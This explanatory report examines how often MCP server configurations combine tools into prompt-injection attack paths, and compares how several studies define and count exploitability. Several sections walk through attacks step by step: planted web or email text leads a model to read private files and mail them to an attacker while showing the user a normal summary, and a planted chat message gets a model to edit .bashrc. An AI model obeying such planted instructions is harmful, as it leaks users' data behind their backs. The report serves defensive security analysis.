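# How often real MCP server configurations contain exploitable tool combinations

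## How separate MCP servers come to form one attack path

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for linking AI services. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, Anthropic says the products that have adopted it include ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

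One application can use many of these outside programs at once, which creates a security problem. A program that reads web pages, one that opens files, and one that sends e-mail each do little harm alone. But if a single model can use all three, an outsider who can publish a web page may be able to get a file off the user's computer without breaking into any of the programs.

### Hosts, servers, tools and configurations

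An MCP host, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the application that runs the model and connects it to servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host through the protocol. It may work on files on the user's machine or connect to an internet service such as a mail provider. A tool is one function that a server offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the official specification that covers them, gives each tool a name, a text description and an input schema, which formally lists the parameters the tool accepts. Its example tool, get_weather, requires one parameter, a location.

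Users find servers in registries (public catalogues such as PulseMCP) and add the ones they want to a configuration, which is the set of servers that one host uses. The configuration is usually a short JSON file, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes its layout. The file gives a command that the host runs to start each local server, and an address for each remote server. An entry can also hold environment variables, which often contain access tokens.

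Take a user who has put three servers into Cursor's configuration file (the Gmail package name is a placeholder):

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "fetch": {
      "command": "uvx",
      "args": ["mcp-server-fetch"]
    },
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "/Users/ana/Documents"]
    },
    "gmail": {
      "command": "npx",
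      "args": ["-y", "<gmail-server-package>"]
    }
  }
}
```

Fetch retrieves web pages and converts them for the model to read. Filesystem reads and writes files inside the folders that the configuration lists. The Model Context Protocol project publishes both as reference servers in its public code repository and warns that they are educational examples, not production-ready. The Gmail server handles mail and is not part of that collection. A single configuration entry can add many tools. For example, the filesystem extension that Anthropic (2026) lists for Claude is built on the same reference server and has fourteen tools, including read_file, write_file and search_files.

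The trio comes from an attack experiment in *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose it because fetch and filesystem are official servers, all three are popular, and they judged the combination to be a typical office set-up. They did not count how many users have all three.

### From a request to a tool call and back

Cursor, the host, creates a separate client for each MCP server it connects to. A client is the part of the host that maintains the connection to one server. The host uses the client to send a tools/list request and receive descriptions of that server's tools.

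The user now asks for a summary of a web page. According to Li and Gao, the host sends the model three things: the system prompt, which contains the host's standing instructions; the list of available tools; and the context, which includes the user's requests so far. The tool list covers every connected server, plus any tools built into the host.

The model reads the descriptions, chooses fetch, and returns the tool's name with the page's address as a parameter, but it doesn't run the tool itself. The host turns that output into a tools/call request to the fetch server, which downloads the page and returns the text through the client to the host. The host passes the text to the model, which can then write the summary or request another tool first. If it requests another tool, the process repeats, and the user doesn't have to type anything in between.

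Whether the user must approve each tool call depends on the host. Li and Gao looked at Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and report that hosts ask for confirmation of each call by default but also offer an auto-run mode, either for all tools or for those the user selects. The MCP specification allows auto-run because it recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call to avoid data exfiltration (the unauthorised sending of data out of a system).

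Li and Gao found that hosts invoke the tool the model returns without independently verifying it. In their tests, hosts even tried to call tools that no longer existed and appeared only in the conversation history.

### Separate connections, one context

Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. In the example, the fetch server receives a web address but no information that a Gmail server exists. The host keeps the full conversation and aggregates context across its clients.

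That aggregation links the servers. The web page from fetch and the file from filesystem end up in the same context, and the model reads all of it before choosing its next tool from one pooled list. Pooling is common enough that the specification includes advice on name clashes, such as when two servers each offer a tool called "search". The NSA guidance warns that servers with no direct connection can still be exposed to information that the client shares freely, which makes leaks more likely.

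Data crosses from one server to another by the same route. In the revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes MCP as stateless, meaning that every request is self-contained. If a shopping server creates a basket, the model receives the basket's identifier as text, and the tools specification makes the model responsible for copying it into the next call. Nothing in that mechanism confines the copying to one server. A string from the filesystem server can go into the body of an e-mail, and often it should, since "send this report to my colleague" is a legitimate request. A host that banned all such transfers would lose much of the benefit of connecting several servers.

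A host can instead coordinate several servers in its own code and keep intermediate results out of the model's context, as AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* points out. Such a host would be less exposed, but in the assistants that Li and Gao describe, tool results go back to the model.

### Indirect prompt injection and the three roles

A language model receives both instructions and data as text. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in content that the model reads while doing a legitimate task. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a page that contains text addressed to the model, the model may act on that text as though the user had written it. An individual draft on MCP security, posted with the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, attributes the weakness to tools that return outside content to the model without sanitising it. Whoever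 controls that content can then alter what the model does next.

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker needs only a place to put text that the victim's host will later retrieve and an endpoint, such as an e-mail inbox, to receive the stolen data. The attacker controls no server, cannot tamper with network traffic, and needs no prior knowledge of the victim's files or configuration.

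In the fetch, filesystem and Gmail example, every server is legitimate and does what its description says. In other attacks, the user has installed a malicious server. The NSA guidance describes one in which researchers used a hostile server's tool descriptions to make the client expose messages from a trusted WhatsApp server.

Zhao and colleagues divide the attack into three phases, each of which needs a tool with a particular capability:

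- An ingestion tool brings in text that an outsider could have written. Web fetchers, search tools and social-media readers belong here.
- A private-data tool reads files, messages or records that the user would not publish.
- An outbound tool can send or publish text where an outsider can read it, for instance by e-mail or by posting to a website.

A dangerous combination is a set of tools in one configuration that together provide every capability a specified attack needs. Data theft requires all three roles. An Illinois Tech guide lists nearly the same roles as the "lethal trifecta", though researchers disagree on exactly which tools qualify.

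### The example, call by call

In the three-server configuration, with auto-run switched on, the attack takes this order:

1. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the model calls fetch. The page text enters the context with the attacker's instructions inside it.
2. The model follows those instructions and calls read_file on the filesystem server. The contents of a private file enter the context.
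3. The model calls send_mail on the Gmail server, with the file's contents as the body and the attacker's address as the recipient.
4. The model gives the user the summary.

The user sees a normal answer to a routine question. Zhao and colleagues use the configuration file, mcp.json, as their example of a stolen file. It is a good target because it can hold the keys to the user's other services. With confirmation switched on, the host would ask the user to approve a file read and an outgoing e-mail. A summary needs neither, so an attentive user could refuse. The model may also ignore the planted text. When the researchers ran this chain on seven models, some completed it in most trials and others never did.

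No server in the sequence has a bug that its developer could patch. Fetch retrieved the page the user asked for, filesystem opened a file in a folder it had permission to read, and Gmail sent a message from the user's own account. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to MCP, which lets untrusted content influence later tool calls and has no fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do once a task has started. The models also seem to contribute, since the same three servers were safe with some of them and unsafe with others, though Zhao and colleagues say the flaw does not lie in the models as such.

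### Taking a server away

Removing any one of the three servers breaks this path. Without fetch, the model never reads the page containing the instructions. Without filesystem, it reads the instructions but has no tool to open the file. Without Gmail, it can read the file but cannot email it.

Narrowing a permission can have the same effect as removal. The filesystem entry lists the folders the server may open, and if they contain only material the user has already published, read_file gives an attacker nothing worth taking. According to the IETF draft, MCP filesystem tools frequently expose more paths than their function requires, so this safeguard is often weak in practice. A tool's role also can't be determined from its name alone, because read_file can be harmless on one machine and a private-data tool on another.

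Breaking one path may leave others open. The Gmail server, for example, can read mail as well as send it, and anyone can email the user. Zhao and colleagues used its read_mail tool as the ingestion step in a different chain, so an attacker who can't use fetch can email the user instead of publishing a page. If filesystem is removed, the mailbox still contains private data. One mail server can therefore fill all three roles, as the researchers demonstrated with a Microsoft 365 server, where instructions in an incoming email led the model to list old messages and send them out. Removing Gmail doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a fetch tool that accepts any address can send data out inside the address it requests.

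The tools available to the model include the host's built-in tools, which never appear in the configuration file. These can fill a missing role, so a survey that looks only at the installed servers will miss the attack paths they complete. Docker's *Filesystem Tool*, for example, documents a built-in tool that lets agents read, write and search files and accepts absolute paths as given. On such a host, agents can still read files after the filesystem server is removed. A built-in web tool can likewise replace fetch. A shell, which runs arbitrary commands on the computer, can replace any of the three servers. Zhao and colleagues found that a command-execution tool could download a page, read a file or upload the result, and they note that some hosts have command execution built in.

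The risk therefore depends on the whole configuration, its permissions and the host it runs on. Measuring it means finding both the share of real configurations that contain every part of such a path and the share in which the attack would work, given the model in use, the confirmation settings and the files within reach. The second share cannot be larger than the first and may be much smaller.

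## What studies mean by "exploitable"

Studies of MCP servers define "exploitable" differently. Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security software, applied the word to MCP servers with two specific traits. Zhao and colleagues applied it to single tools that performed a risky action in a test. Two studies can therefore report very different percentages even if their findings about each server are compatible.

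### Five levels of evidence

The claims fall into five levels, from the easiest to establish to the hardest:

1. A tool has a risky capability, judging by its name and description.
2. A configuration holds a dangerous combination, meaning every capability that a stated attack needs.
3. Each of those capabilities works. Someone has run the tools and seen them do what the attack needs.
4. An attack succeeds in a test. Researchers plant instructions, and the data reaches a destination they chose.
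5. An attack has occurred, against someone who had not agreed to a test.

This order holds only when all five claims concern the same configuration. Zhao and colleagues tested thousands of tools one at a time. Their tests are better evidence about each tool than its description, but they don't show that anyone has installed an exploitable combination of tools.

Fewer than one in five of the tools that Zhao and colleagues initially identified as risky were confirmed as risky when they ran them. This is partly because testing was difficult. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to open, for instance because sign-up required a credit card. A tool that failed may still work for a user who has the account.

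An attack can also fail even when every tool in the chain works. One test chain combined a web scraper, a Monday.com tool that reads work plans, and a tool that creates named folders on the record-collecting site Discogs. The attack failed in all ten trials. The researchers attribute this to the tools being so unrelated that planted text could not easily lead the model from one to the next.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Simon Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products from which researchers managed to extract data, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's official MCP server. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities. These tests on real products show that theft was possible, but not that anyone lost data.

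### Definitions that rest on capabilities

By the weakest definition, a single risky capability is enough to make a server exploitable. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports an analysis by Noma Security, which checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills (add-on instructions that an agent loads) against eight categories of risky capability. Most MCP servers deployed in organisations had high-risk capabilities. By this definition, a server that can run code counts even if the model using it never reads text from an outsider.

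Pynt examined 281 MCP setups and rated a setup "high risk" if it both exposed a sensitive capability and processed input from an untrusted source. VentureBeat gives code execution, file-system access and privileged API calls as examples of sensitive capabilities, and web scraping, Slack messages, e-mail and RSS feeds as examples of untrusted input. A server that reads both web pages and local files meets both conditions even if it has no way to send data out.

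Pynt's press release goes further than this classification, calling setups with both traits "fully exploitable with no human approval" and describing them as live configurations found in the wild. But Yosef, Pynt's chief security scientist, explains in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* that the setups came from public documentation and well-known open-source agent frameworks. Documentation shows how someone could set up a server, but not who runs it, which files are within reach, or whether the user has to confirm each call. According to the outside summary *MCP Poses Security Risks*, Yosef did attack some real setups, and in some cases unsafe input from one server made another run commands. Pynt's percentages, however, are based on the two labels rather than on these successful tests, so they count combinations that are dangerous in theory.

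The "lethal trifecta", which Willison published in June 2025, adds the ability to send data out. An agent has the trifecta if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. The definition applies to the whole agent, so the capabilities can come from one server or several. The GitHub server had all three because it could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

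For Willison, untrusted content includes images as well as text. External communication includes links the user might click and any HTTP request a tool can make, even one that only loads an image.

This breadth affects how many servers an attack needs. Zhao and colleagues count a tool as outbound only if it can send or publish arbitrary text to an external endpoint, and only six of the 487 ingestion tools they confirmed also met that requirement. By Willison's standard, a fetch tool that accepts any address is both an ingestion tool and an outbound tool, so fetch and filesystem would complete the trifecta without a mail server. A survey that labels fetch only as an ingestion tool would miss that pair.

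### A definition that depends on the session

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is a design rule, not a way of measuring prevalence. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
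- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and that a person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta because it includes changing state, and an agent can delete a file or make a payment without leaking anything. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* and acknowledged that his own trifecta covers only data theft. Meta doesn't define "change state", so it is unclear whether an agent writing a note to its own memory would count.

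The rule is narrower in other respects, because restricting a tool can remove a property. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that reads incoming messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. Unrestricted, it has all three properties. It stays within the rule if it reads mail only from trusted senders, works in a test environment with no sensitive data, or writes only to trusted recipients, or if a human approves each draft. An agent may also browse the internet and later open internal systems in the same session, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it switches.

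Two people with identical lists of servers can therefore differ in whether they meet the rule. A survey of installed servers can find potentially exploitable combinations, but the list alone doesn't show who wrote the incoming text, who approves the calls or in what order the agent works.

### Definitions that require observed behaviour

Zhao and colleagues went beyond descriptions by running the tools. For each capability that a description suggested, they wrote a prompt that named the tool, had a real host such as Cursor carry it out, and examined the chat log. Each role had its own pass mark:

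- An ingestion tool passed if outside content entered the conversation.
- A private-data tool passed if it reached fake secrets that the researchers had planted, or other sensitive data such as environment variables or message histories.
- An outbound tool passed if the host called it with sensitive data among the parameters.

A language model judged the logs first. Three reviewers then checked its verdicts and settled disagreements by majority vote.

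A tool that passes does its job when the user asks for it by name. Because the prompts asked for the tools openly, the results give no evidence on whether a model would obey hidden instructions to use them. An outbound tool can pass on a call that contains a secret, which shows that the tool accepts such data but not that an outsider could read it at the other end.

The researchers tested complete attacks separately, on ten three-tool chains. They counted a chain as successful if any of ten trials ended in confirmed theft, so a chain that worked once counts the same as one that worked eight times. They also distinguished technical exploitability, which they measured with auto-run switched on, from exploitability in everyday use, where a person may refuse a tool call.

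An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, set a stricter standard for individual servers. They built MCPZoo, a large collection of running MCP servers, and reviewed a sample of the warnings that scanners produced about them. Two reviewers read the scanner's evidence, the source code and the runtime data, and ran the interaction in question where they could. They accepted a warning only if the evidence showed a concrete vulnerable behaviour or a reachable unsafe flow of data or control. They did not count broad capability, suspicious wording or a model's unverifiable inference as sufficient evidence. In one kind of false alarm, scanners reported leaked credentials because an input field was named "token", although the field gave no access to a secret.

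On the five-level scale, a concrete vulnerable behaviour comes close to a successful test attack. A reachable unsafe flow requires less, since a reviewer can trace it through the code without stealing anything. Both standards apply to one server at a time, so they aren't designed to find a path that runs from fetch through filesystem to Gmail. It is uncertain how the reviewers would judge fetch alone. An and colleagues describe a real problem in an e-commerce server whose code lets unsafe outside input reach the model. Fetch also delivers outside text to the model, but does so by design.

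None of these definitions requires an actual attack, so no percentage that relies on them measures how often people lose data.

### Combinations, malicious servers and coding flaws

A "percentage of vulnerable servers" can also refer to three separate problems.

The danger comes from the configuration as a whole rather than any one server, so the natural measure is the share of configurations that contain a dangerous combination. A share of servers makes sense only for counting servers that have every required capability themselves.

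With a malicious server, the developer is the attacker. Studies usually measure this threat by the share of published components that contain hostile code or instructions. Straiker, a security vendor, judged about 5% of the skills it analysed on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent extensions, to be overtly malicious or dangerous in a less clear-cut way. It also reports that malicious skills from ClawHub drained cryptocurrency wallets. Those were actual attacks, by Straiker's account, but skills are not MCP servers, and the attacks are not evidence about combinations of non-malicious tools. Zhao and colleagues regard malicious-server attacks as harder to carry out because the victim must first install or trust an unverified server. Software that detects malicious servers doesn't solve the combination problem, since it would find nothing wrong with fetch, filesystem or Gmail.

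A coding flaw is a mistake in a non-malicious server. In command injection, for example, a server inserts a parameter such as a file name into a shell command without checking it. Someone who controls the file name can add a second command, and the computer runs both. The developer can fix this with a patch.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) searched 222 public repositories of Python MCP servers for coding flaws. It used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and matched the findings to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It found at least one match in 191 repositories (86.0%). A repository could count without anyone having exploited it, and the study did not cover the effects of prompt injection on the model. The "exploit chains" it describes are weaknesses that occur together in one repository, not tools that a user has installed from different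 servers.

The 86% and Straiker's 5% are not comparable with each other or with a share of dangerous combinations. The problems can overlap, though. If a calculator server has a command injection flaw, an attacker who exploits it gains a shell, which can supply a capability that the rest of the configuration lacks. A survey based on tool descriptions would still classify the calculator as harmless.

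### Four hard cases

All the capability-based definitions count the fetch, filesystem and Gmail example as exploitable when nothing restricts it, but they differ on less typical tools. The table applies each definition as its source words it, and entries are uncertain where that wording is ambiguous.

| Case | Two conditions (Pynt) | Three roles (Zhao and colleagues) | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | MCPZoo review |
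|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a search tool limited to one trusted site bring in untrusted text? | Unclear | If outsiders can write there | If outsiders can write there | If untrusted people can write there | Only with a demonstrated unsafe flow |
| Does a tool that writes only to the user's own tracker supply the harmful action? | Probably, as a sensitive operation | Yes, in practice | If outsiders can read the tracker | Yes, as a change of state | Only with a demonstrated unsafe flow |
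| Is a shell tool dangerous by itself? | Unclear | Yes | Yes, with internet access and private files | Yes, unless restricted or supervised | Only with a demonstrated unsafe flow |
| Is a web reader dangerous with a tool that can delete files but not send them? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the files matter | Only with a demonstrated unsafe flow |

Whether a search tool limited to one trusted site is exploitable depends on who can write on that site. GitHub is a reputable company, but anyone can file an issue in a public repository, and researchers exploited its MCP server by placing an attacker's text in such an issue. A search limited to pages that only the user's colleagues can edit is much safer. One example in Meta's advice fits this distinction because it filters data by author.

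In practice, surveys use cruder criteria. Zhao and colleagues define an ingestion tool as one that can access sources an attacker might control, but their test also accepted outside content that they hadn't planted, so a tool could pass without proof that an attacker could write to its source. Pynt's examples of untrusted input include Slack messages, although a company usually knows who belongs to its Slack workspace. This suggests that Pynt classified sources by type without checking who could write to each one.

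When a tool writes only to the user's own tracker, planted instructions can make a model copy a password into a private task list, but the attacker still can't read it. The write becomes a leak if the attacker belongs to the workspace, the list is public, or the tool accepts a destination that the attacker controls.

Zhao and colleagues count such tools as outbound, and their test chains include ones that create issues in Linear, items in Monday.com and content in Notion. At least three of their nine successful chains ended with such a tool. In their threat model, the attacker controls the receiving endpoint, so these results apply to an ordinary user only if an outsider could read that user's workspace. Under the Rule of Two, the tool counts regardless, because creating a task changes state. A developer could still argue for an exception when only trusted colleagues can see the tracker,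 since Meta accepts a similar limit on e-mail recipients.

Zhao and colleagues found two tools that qualified for all three roles, and one of them, execute-command, runs shell commands. It can complete an attack alone only if the model first uses it to download text that an outsider wrote. Otherwise, the attack needs another ingestion tool to begin.

The labels can also understate what a shell can do. Zhao and colleagues put DesktopCommanderMCP in their command-execution category but counted none of its tools as ingestion or outbound tools. VentureBeat's summary of Pynt's report lists code execution under sensitive capabilities, so it is unclear whether text that a shell downloads would also count as untrusted input. Meta describes a coding agent that can run code on production systems and still satisfy the Rule of Two, because a filter keeps untrusted data out of its context. The MCPZoo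 reviewers would not accept a warning merely because a shell server runs commands as advertised, but they could accept one about a calculator that runs commands by mistake.

An agent with a web reader and a file-deletion tool can let an outsider wipe a folder, even though the two tools cannot leak data. Pynt's two conditions cover this pair, but the trifecta does not, and Zhao and colleagues leave attacks that write files or run commands to future work. The Rule of Two covers the pair when the files belong to a sensitive system, but not when the agent works in an isolated sandbox. Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between untrusted input and state change "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk" after Willison objected that the combination could still cause harm.

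If the tool can write files as well as delete them, an attacker may be able to use the pair to leak data. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which a planted chat message gets the model to add a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a new shell. The added line downloads and runs the attacker's script, which lets the attacker run commands on the computer and send files out, even though the configuration contained no outbound tool.

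### The case for a broad definition and for a narrow one

The best argument for a broad definition is that people choose their servers before anyone attacks them. A test result depends on the model and the wording of the planted text, and both can change while the configuration stays the same. For example, a configuration that was safe with one model may become unsafe when the user switches to a model that follows planted instructions.

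A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Willison summarises an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. By adapting their attacks over many attempts, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. When Zhao and colleagues compared models, they tried three styles of prompt five times each. A model that resisted all fifteen attempts might not resist an attacker who keeps revising the prompt.

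Vendors' fixes support the same conclusion. According to Willison, vendors usually fixed data-theft exploits by blocking the route through which data could leave, which removes a capability rather than relying on the model to refuse.

One argument for a narrow definition is that people install tools for these very capabilities. Willison himself calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools. An and colleagues sorted the tools in their collection by capability and placed about 94% in the high-risk or medium-risk groups. Of the servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one of eight scanners, with little difference between popular and obscure ones. A user who learns that nearly everything is risky still doesn't know which server to remove first. An and colleagues warn that people who treat such alerts as proof may misdirect their effort and overlook real vulnerabilities.

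This objection is strongest against counts of single capabilities. A dangerous combination is more specific, because it identifies a path and shows which removal would break it. But the label no longer helps rank configurations once they are large enough, and Pynt's own estimate reaches 92% for ten servers. The narrow standard can miss dangerous combinations, because a reviewer who checks servers one by one could approve all three in the fetch, filesystem and Gmail example, even though together they leaked data in most trials with Cursor's default model.

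For someone deciding what to install, the broad definition is the better guide. But a claim about how many configurations are "exploitable" should require at least a successful test, and most of the published percentages don't meet that standard. Defenders who use the broad definition can still rank their findings by the restrictions Meta describes. A mail tool that can write only to colleagues is less urgent than one that can write to any address.

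## What the public registries contain

Anyone can read a registry, so researchers can collect thousands of MCP servers without access to any user's computer. Surveys of registries can show how common the parts of a dangerous combination are among the servers on offer, but not which servers people put in the same configuration.

The most detailed of these surveys, *Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), first reported that 78.5% of 1,360 servers had at least one tool an attacker could use. The May 2026 revision, titled *Parasites in the Toolchain*, puts the figure at 27.2%. Both versions cover the same servers and tools, but the researchers relied on tool descriptions for the first figure and ran the tools for the second.

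### From 12,700 servers to 1,360

The researchers gathered 12,700 servers from two hosting platforms, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and from Awesome MCP Servers, a list on GitHub. They followed each listing to its GitHub project, removed duplicates, and recorded the command that starts the server.

They then kept only servers that npx (for Node.js packages) or uvx (for Python packages) can run directly. These commands download a published package and its dependencies, then start it. This left 2,191 servers; the others had to be compiled or needed further set-up. The researchers tried to connect to all of them and succeeded with 1,360, about 11% of the servers they had gathered. Of these, 784 came from PulseMCP, 310 from MCP Market and 266 from Awesome MCP Servers. The 1,360 servers offered 12,230 tools in total.

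Restricting the sample to npx and uvx packages makes some sense for a study of everyday risk, because these servers are probably easier to install than most. A user can add one with a few lines of JSON, as the example configuration does for fetch and filesystem. But the sample leaves out servers written in other languages and servers that run only at a remote address.

Other surveys lose most of their servers in a similar way. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file-access risks, began with 21,097 listings from nine registries, and 7,222 servers reached the measurement stage. Of these, 86.3% of the Python servers, 72.7% of the Node.js servers, 23.5% of the Go servers and 11.9% of the Rust servers started. PulseMCP supplied 84% of the servers that started.

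With losses on this scale, the choice of denominator can greatly change a result. Static analysis in *My Credentials, Please* flagged 2,818 servers for potential vulnerabilities, which is 13.4% of the whole catalogue but 66% of the 4,292 servers for which the analysis returned a result. The 370 servers that make up Zhao and colleagues' 27.2% figure are 2.9% of the 12,700 they gathered. The lower percentage would be misleading because it treats every server they didn't test as harmless.

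### Labelling the tools

Three language models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4) classified every tool using its name, description and input schema. Each model received all of a server's tools together and marked which of the three roles, if any, each tool could fill. A tool received a label only if all three models assigned it. The researchers chose this strict rule to avoid false labels, accepting that it would miss some borderline tools.

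On this basis, 5,666 tools had at least one role. They included 2,652 ingestion tools, 2,121 private-data tools and 1,144 outbound tools, and 235 tools had more than one role. Sixteen of these had all three roles, and all sixteen run commands.

Three human reviewers checked the models' judgements. Their agreement was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this sort of task, but reviewers who knew the definitions still sometimes disagreed about how to apply them.

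Some of the models' labels look doubtful. For the server of Freshdesk, a customer-support service, the models labelled 32 tools as ingestion tools and 13 as outbound tools, but none as private-data tools. A support ticket can easily fit both the ingestion and private-data roles in an attack, because it was written by a customer, who might be an attacker, and may contain details that the company would never publish. One private-data label would have given the Freshdesk server all three roles. For the server of Mailchimp, a service for sending marketing e-mail, the models labelled all 38 tools as private-data tools and nothing else.

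The researchers then ran the labelled tools in a real host and applied the pass marks described earlier. The table compares the results from descriptions with the results from these tests.

| What the researchers counted | From descriptions | Confirmed by running |
|---|---|---|
| Tools with at least one role | 5,666 (46.3%) | 1,062 (8.7%) |
| Servers with at least one such tool | 1,067 (78.5%) | 370 (27.2%) |
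| Servers with all three roles | 93 (6.8%) | 2 (0.15%) |

The published figures contain two small errors. The first version gives the share of labelled tools as 46.41%, although 5,666 out of 12,230 is 46.3%. In the revised version, the counts of servers with each set of roles add up to 368, not 370. Neither is large enough to affect the findings.

### A part of a chain and a whole one

The 27.2% figure is the share of servers with at least one confirmed tool that fills any role in an attack. It includes servers that can only fetch web pages, which can't steal a file by themselves, so it isn't the share of servers that are exploitable on their own.

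Only the two servers in the bottom row, or 0.15%, could supply every part. This figure can understate the risk because it applies only to a user who installs one server and has no useful tools built into the host. It leaves out combinations of servers such as fetch, filesystem and Gmail.

Different kinds of server tend to supply different roles. In the revised results, more information-retrieval servers had a confirmed ingestion tool than any other kind (36 of 152). Development and testing servers led for private data (32 of 110), and communication and e-mail servers were the most likely to have an outbound tool (20 of 54). A person who wants an assistant to look things up, work on local files and send messages will therefore tend to install servers that together fill all three roles, even though hardly any single server does.

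Ten servers, less than 1% of the servers, accounted for 408 of the 5,666 labelled tools, or about 7%. Canvas LMS, a server for a teaching platform, had 52 labelled tools out of 53. A user who adds it gets all of them at once, so the share of servers is more informative than the share of tools for someone choosing servers.

### Why the count fell fivefold

Testing cut the number of ingestion tools from 2,652 to 487. A tool could fail because its label was wrong, because the researchers couldn't get it to work, or because it worked but did not meet the pass mark.

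Descriptions are a weak guide to what a tool will do. A tool described as fetching URLs might accept only addresses on its developer's service, and one that reads files might be confined to a folder of sample data. A model given only the descriptions could reasonably label both tools as risky, and testing them would correct the labels.

About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't open. Others needed Kubernetes (software for managing groups of machines), a MySQL database or a desktop application, and several ran unreliably even when set up correctly. All 1,360 servers had already connected and listed their tools, but a server can often do that without a working account and then fail when the model calls one.

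The missing accounts may have lowered the measured shares. As a rough estimate, if the 30% refers to the 1,360 servers and none of the blocked servers had a confirmed tool, leaving them out would raise the share of servers with a confirmed tool from 27.2% to about 39%. If the blocked servers also had an average number of tools, leaving them out would raise the share of tools that were confirmed from 8.7% to about 12%.

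That is still far below 46%, so missing accounts explain only part of the fall unless the blocked servers had many more labelled tools than the rest. Some may have, since the ten servers with the most labelled tools include Canvas LMS, Azure DevOps, Freshdesk and Mailchimp, which all use accounts on outside services.

The results by category fit this explanation. Among development and testing servers, 55 had a private-data tool according to the descriptions and 32 according to the tests. Among project-management servers, the number fell from 58 to 5. A tester can often try a development tool on local files, but a project tracker needs an account with private data in it, so opening a new, empty account would not be enough.

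The fall from 93 complete servers to 2 fits the missing-accounts explanation less well. If missing accounts were the main problem, the tools on a server should mostly have passed or failed together. In the 14 named categories, 21.4% of the servers labelled for ingestion kept that role after testing, as did 30.2% of those labelled for private data and 26.1% of those labelled for outbound tools. If whole servers passed or failed, about 20 of the 93 should have kept all three roles. If each role passed or failed independently, only 1.7% should have, or one or two servers, which is consistent with the two that did.

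This suggests that many tools failed for reasons specific to each tool, such as a wrong label or a strict pass mark. The evidence isn't conclusive, because servers with all three roles may often be large commercial platforms, where accounts are hardest to get. The researchers could settle this by publishing the reason for each failure.

For now, 8.7% is best treated as a low estimate of the share of risky tools. The tests could only remove tools from the list of 5,666, so any risky tool that one of the three models had overlooked was not counted. However, the loose ingestion test could inflate the figure by passing a tool that reads an official price feed, even if no outsider can put instructions there.

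### A larger collection and different shares

Wu, Chen and colleagues announced the MCPZoo dataset in a three-page paper, *MCPZoo*, in December 2025, and the full study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, followed in July 2026. The researchers collected 156,842 listings from eight MCP catalogues and from npm and PyPI, the general package registries for JavaScript and Python. They removed empty projects, documentation and code that wasn't an MCP server, which left 113,927 listings. They then merged listings that pointed to the same repository, which left 64,611.

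MCPZoo kept ready-made packages and used AI agents to try to repair the other servers. One agent wrote a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building an isolated environment where the server can run. A second started the server and requested its list of tools. If that failed, a third read the error messages and suggested a correction. The agents had up to five attempts. This worked for 37,288 servers, or 57.7%. Only 2,428 servers ran from their developer's own Dockerfile without changes.

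Outside requirements, mainly credentials and existing infrastructure, caused 63.6% of the failures. For example, one Google Workspace server won't start without valid access tokens. Faults in the code or its configuration caused another 15.7%.

Two researchers checked 100 of the results by hand. They confirmed all 70 successes in that sample and also called some harmless tools on those servers. For the other servers, success means that the server started and returned a valid list of tools. Zhao and colleagues' 1,360 servers had also done this before testing, but most of the tools the team had labelled then failed.

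The MCPZoo researchers sorted the tools in their collection, about 370,000, into seven categories. The classification was automated, with some checking, so the results are comparable to the labels that Zhao and colleagues took from descriptions, not to the tools they confirmed.

| Role in an attack | Zhao and colleagues, from descriptions | Nearest MCPZoo category | Share in MCPZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
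| Ingestion | 21.7% | Retrieves remote information | 47.2% |
| Private data | 17.3% | Retrieves local information | 7.8% |
| Outbound | 9.4% | Sends data out | 21.0% |

The remaining MCPZoo tools modify local files (9.9%), run commands or scripts (6.7%), supply prompts (1.1%) or do something else, such as arithmetic (6.3%).

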